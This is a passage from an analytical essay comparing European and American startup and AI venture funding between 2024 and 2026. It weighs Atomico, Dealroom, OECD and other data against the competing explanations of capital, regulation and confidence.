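TechCrunch's *Venture funding in Europe fell to $45B in 2024, says Atomico* (2024) was among the gloomier accounts, finding "a lot of sobering reading" in the report, above all on exits. Stock-market listings had brought in just $3 billion that year and acquisitions $10 billion, in a market that had regularly passed $50 billion. TechCrunch also noted that American AI companies were on course to raise $2 billion more than all European start-ups combined. The arithmetic is right, but TechCrunch attributed the American total to very large rounds at companies like OpenAI, whose 2024 round closed after Atomico's data cutoff.

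Silicon Republic's *Despite a drop in VC funding, Europe on track for growth* (2024) repeated Atomico's view that the market had reached an "equilibrium" and returned to its long-term path. TechCrunch saw the same $2 billion fall in funding from 2023 as a reason to doubt that view. Atomico later revised its figures by more than $2 billion, so the fall supports neither reading.

Writing for Euronews, Davies covered both Europe's lag in AI funding and American companies' recruitment of European staff. Europe had advertised more AI jobs than the United States in 2023, but in 2024 American start-ups were hiring faster. The headline used the word "poaching", which is strong for a loss of almost 500 technical workers in a year from a sector that employs 3.5 million. By March 2026, Dealroom and Prosus found that the net flow of AI specialists from Europe to the United States was at its lowest in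 a decade, with about 325,000 specialists working in each. The Dutch news site IO+ stressed the funding gap.

State of European Tech itself quotes Sandro Gianella, head of policy for Europe at OpenAI, which sells AI technology. He urged governments to act quickly by "prioritizing competitiveness and policies that help all sectors embrace this technology."

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, rejects competitiveness as the frame for AI policy. It published its essay in October 2024 in response to Draghi, a month before Atomico's report, but the objection also applies to Atomico, which assumes that a region with less AI investment is worse off. If public policy should aim at something other than winning a race, the size of the American lead does not determine how much Europe ought to spend.

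### Is Europe catching up?

European funding has grown a great deal since 2024. Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN* (2026) reports Atomico's newest total of $81 billion, compared with a projection of $44 billion a year earlier. The new total roughly equals the 2022 figure but is still a fifth below the 2021 peak. Atomico's *State of European Tech 2026* (2026) describes the growth as the fastest in five years.

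A good part of the money arrived late. Tech.eu's *Europe's tech funding rebounds to €27.8B, fuelled by billion-euro mega-rounds* (2026) counted 732 deals in the third quarter, with a surge in September and heavy investment in AI and cloud computing. Dina (2026), in *AI startups drive Europe’s best funding quarter in four years*, drew a similar conclusion from Crunchbase data. If Atomico again extrapolated from the first nine months, it assumed that rounds of this size would continue through the autumn.

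Yet Atomico also writes that "the AI cycle" has halved Europe's share of global investment from its peak. Both statements can be true. If the share peaked in 2022, for example, when Europe raised about as much as in 2026, global investment must have doubled since. AI is a plausible reason, since its share of global venture capital rose from 30% in 2022 to 61% in 2025, according to OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). A region that attracts a smaller share of AI investment than of other investment loses overall share when money moves into AI, even if its own companies are raising more than before.

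Europe fell further behind the United States in AI funding in 2025. Dealroom and Prosus report that European AI funding rose 58% that year to $21.8 billion. Their figures for the United States add up to $164 billion, about twice what Dealroom had counted for 2024. US funding grew from 6.3 times Europe's to 7.5 times, and the gap widened from $68 billion to $142 billion. Europe would have lost even more ground if the comparison used Dealroom's higher European total for 2024. Since 2023, Europe has attracted 11% of the world's AI venture capital and the United States 77%.

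The OECD, using a different database, finds a similar ratio for 2025. It counts $194 billion for American AI companies, $15.8 billion for the EU and $13.8 billion for the United Kingdom. The American total is 6.6 times that of the EU and the United Kingdom combined, and about 12 times that of the EU alone. Atomico's 2024 claim that Europe had "far greater" momentum than the United States was based on proportional growth since 2015. By 2025 the United States was ahead on that measure too.

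Including Britain also raises the figures for "Europe" considerably. Tech.eu's *More capital, fewer deals* (2026) found that British technology companies raised €18.7 billion in the first half of 2026, three times as much as German ones and half the combined total for the six leading countries. AI was the largest sector in Tech.eu's data, at €5.9 billion. That is at most 16% of the European total, while Dealroom and Prosus reported 30% or more for 2025. Tech.eu probably classifies many companies that use AI as fintech or health instead.

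### A few giant rounds or the whole market

One objection is that these figures reflect OpenAI and its closest rivals more than American start-ups in general. Dealroom and Prosus's breakdown of 2025 AI funding by stage can be used to test this, with late-stage meaning rounds of $100 million or more.

| AI funding in 2025 | Europe | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | $3.6 billion | $4.9 billion | 1.4 |
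| Breakout stage | $6.6 billion | $18.1 billion | 2.7 |
| Late stage | $11.6 billion | $141 billion | 12.2 |
| Total | $21.8 billion | $164 billion | 7.5 |

(The summary of their report gives the late-stage ratio as 9, which doesn't fit the amounts.)

More than nine-tenths of the gap is in late-stage rounds. Below $100 million, the American lead is only 2.3 to 1, slightly less than the 2024 ratio for companies outside AI. Sifted mentions OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's $13 billion round, which together would account for 37% of the whole gap if Dealroom counted them in full. Without them, the late-stage ratio is still 7.6 to 1. Other large American rounds make up a larger share of the gap, about 54%, and some of that money also went to model developers, such as xAI.

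The OECD data support the same conclusion. The world's five largest AI deals in 2025 totaled nearly $63 billion. Even if all five were American, excluding them would still leave the United States with more than four times the AI funding of the EU and Britain combined. European funding also depends on a few deals. Three British deals brought in $6.7 billion, almost a quarter of the total raised by AI companies in the EU and Britain. The world's five largest deals made up about the same share of the global total.

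The OECD places model developers such as Anthropic, Mistral and xAI in IT infrastructure and hosting, a broad industry that also includes data companies like Databricks and received $109.3 billion. Its figure for generative AI, $35.3 billion worldwide, therefore doesn't show how much the model companies raised, since OpenAI's round alone was larger.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Megadeals Fuel Venture Capital Rebound*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, compares the number of deals with their value. Northern America's share of the world's deal count rose by only about six percentage points between 2023 and 2025, and WIPO concludes that most of the regional shift came from larger deals rather than more of them.

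Those checks come out of a much bigger market. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), AI received 34% of the €1.33 trillion in US venture capital between 2020 and 2025, and 18% of Europe's €252 billion. That is about €452 billion against €45 billion. If Europe had devoted the American share to AI, its companies would have received about €40 billion more, a tenth of the difference. The Commission refers to both "EU" and "European" venture capital, so these totals may or may not include British companies, but market size would explain most of the gap either way.

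### Capital, rules or mood

Atomico's next survey roughly tests Wehmeier's claim about pessimism. In the autumn of 2025, according to Sifted, half of the respondents were more optimistic about European technology than a year before, and only 20% were less optimistic. Capital Riesgo's *State of European Tech 2025 report* (2025) reproduces a press release that calls this the "highest level in a decade". Sifted's wording, the highest since 2021, is safer, since 55% of founders were more optimistic in 2015.

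The funding gap did not narrow as the mood improved, and in AI it doubled. The surge of 2026 came a year after the mood improved, as Wehmeier's account would predict. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (2026) also reported signs of recovery in the money that European venture firms raise from their own backers, which came to €3.5 billion in the first quarter. But American AI funding had taken off earlier, and a worldwide AI boom explains both the money and much of the optimism without European attitudes playing a part.

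Atomico put more weight on policy in its 2025 report. Zennström named talent retention, the lack of growth capital and over-regulation as the core problems, and the firm wrote that "this isn't a 'catch-up' story anymore". TechCrunch, in an article reposted in climateerinvest's *Atomico's State Of European Tech Report* (2025), called the edition a piece of advocacy. Wehmeier told TechCrunch that "it's no longer enough to show how far we've come" and that the data should also point the way forward. The report included four policy recommendations, and Wehmeier now spoke of sovereignty, which he described in Startups Magazine as a matter of "agency and choice" rather than protectionism. Desmarais (2025), in *Europe’s tech at ‘crossroads’*, stressed the report's call for sustained investment in AI, defense and climate technology.

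Confidence is still part of the argument. In the 2026 edition, Atomico writes that Europe "must find the conviction" to help its companies grow. Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) reported that Balderton Capital put up billboards that June in London, Paris, Berlin, Munich and Stockholm, in a campaign to shore up faith in European start-ups. Balderton has invested in about 250 companies and, like Atomico, gains if other people think better of the companies it backs.

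The case that regulation is the cause rests largely on what founders say. Almost 70% of them criticized Europe's regulatory environment in the 2025 survey, according to Startups Magazine. But Sifted reports that of the 15% of founders who had moved their headquarters abroad, 51% gave access to funding as the main reason, and about 40% said customers were a big consideration. These answers favor lack of capital as the explanation, though not decisively, because access to customers depends partly on regulation, and divided rules make it harder to sell across Europe.

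As another rough check, Britain's AI companies raised about two and a half times as much as Germany's in 2015, when both countries were in the EU, and 2.7 times as much in 2024, when EU rules no longer bound Britain. This suggests that leaving the EU's system made no dramatic difference to investors, but it is weak evidence about the effect of older regulation, because Britain kept much of the EU law it inherited, including data protection.

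Pärson thinks blaming Brussels is a reflex, and that European founders struggle because they build on infrastructure and platforms that others own. Dealroom and Prosus estimate that Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, which gives his view some support. But most American start-ups also rent their computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so dependence on a large supplier can't by itself explain why they raise more money than European ones. That dependence would matter more if the suppliers favored American companies as investors or early customers.

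That leaves capital, where the evidence is strongest for large rounds. The European Commission finds that EU investors provide most of the money in AI rounds below €10 million but only 26% in rounds above €25 million. S&P Global (2026) reports that private equity and venture firms based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies in 2025, up 83%, while making fewer deals. Their average deal doubled from about $8.5 million to $17 million, still far below the sizes at which Europe falls behind.

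Whether Europe lacks money is less clear. By the OECD's count, investors based in the EU and Britain put $35.2 billion into AI companies around the world in 2025, more than the $29.6 billion that AI companies in the EU and Britain raised from all investors. The surplus is entirely British, and some of it may belong to international funds that invest from London. Even so, these investors had the money, and much of what they chose to fund was elsewhere. This fits Draghi's view that weak demand for capital, as well as weak supply, keeps European venture investment low.

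Pension funds remain the favorite remedy, but the figures cited for them don't agree. Sifted reports Atomico's estimate that another $210 billion would reach European venture capital over ten years if pension funds matched American rates. It also says that European pension funds invested $1 billion in 2024 and lag American funds by a factor of three. Tripling $1 billion would add only $2 billion a year, or $20 billion over ten years. In the Atomico report, Orrick attributes the same $210 billion to pensions and endowments together, which may explain part of the tenfold difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

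An estimate from Dealroom and Prosus has a similar problem. They say that pension funds with €13 trillion in assets could release €100 billion by raising their venture allocation from 0.12% to 3%, but that increase would come to about €374 billion. The €100 billion fits assets of about €3.5 trillion, near the bottom of a range they give elsewhere. The €100 billion would also be a one-time shift, roughly the size of one year's late-stage funding gap in AI.

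Investors also worry about a lack of acquisitions that would let them sell their stakes, which new pension money would not fix. In Atomico's 2025 survey, 43% of investors said this stopped them from investing more, and 36% cited a lack of capital from limited partners. The shortage of acquisitions may be easing, as Dina reports that AI start-ups had bought 195 other start-ups by early October 2026.

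### "Funded equally"

The 2026 edition's most important claim for this dispute is that "funded equally, Europe matches the US in producing $1B+ companies". If that is right, money seems to be what Europe lacks. Atomico said much the same in 2025, when it called European founders "equally capable" of turning investment into companies of that size.

But investors don't fund companies at random. At the rates in the 2024 edition, 83 of every 1,000 American start-ups and 41 of every 1,000 European ones go on to raise a growth-stage round. If investors can tell good companies from weak ones, the 41 are a more select group, and a larger share of them should reach $1 billion. If the two groups reach it at the same rate, something else is holding European companies back, such as a smaller market or a weaker pool to choose from. Equal rates support Atomico's reading only if investors choose so badly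 that the companies they turned down were just as good as the ones they funded.

There is also a mechanical connection between the money and the outcome. A start-up gets its valuation from the price investors pay:

valuation = money raised ÷ share of the company sold

A company that sells 20% of itself for $200 million is then worth $1 billion on paper. Companies that raised the same amount therefore tend to have similar valuations, so a large difference between the two continents would be surprising.

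When funding isn't held equal, European AI companies succeed much less often than American ones. Dealroom and Prosus followed AI companies that raised seed rounds between 2015 and 2020. About 1.4% of the European ones reached a value of $1 billion or yearly revenue of $100 million, compared with roughly 4.5% of the American ones. Lack of capital could explain the difference, so these figures don't refute Atomico, but they show how large a gap its condition "funded equally" leaves out.

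Selection among start-ups may be getting harsher. Tech.eu's *Antler research reveals Europe’s unicorn boom is masking an early-stage funding crisis* (2026) reports Antler's analysis of more than 81,000 funding rounds, which found that Europe was producing billion-dollar companies faster than ever while fewer than one in ten seed-stage start-ups went on to a Series A round. Antler invests in very young companies, so it has an obvious interest in calling this a crisis. But if the figure is right, any later comparison of well-funded companies covers a very small and unusual group.

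A better test would match companies on revenue and growth before they raised money, then follow those that raised it and those that didn't. Another would look at a country where a change in pension rules suddenly gave local funds more to invest, for reasons unrelated to how promising its start-ups were. If more of those start-ups then reached $1 billion in sales or at exit, and not just in private valuations, Atomico's case for capital would be much stronger.
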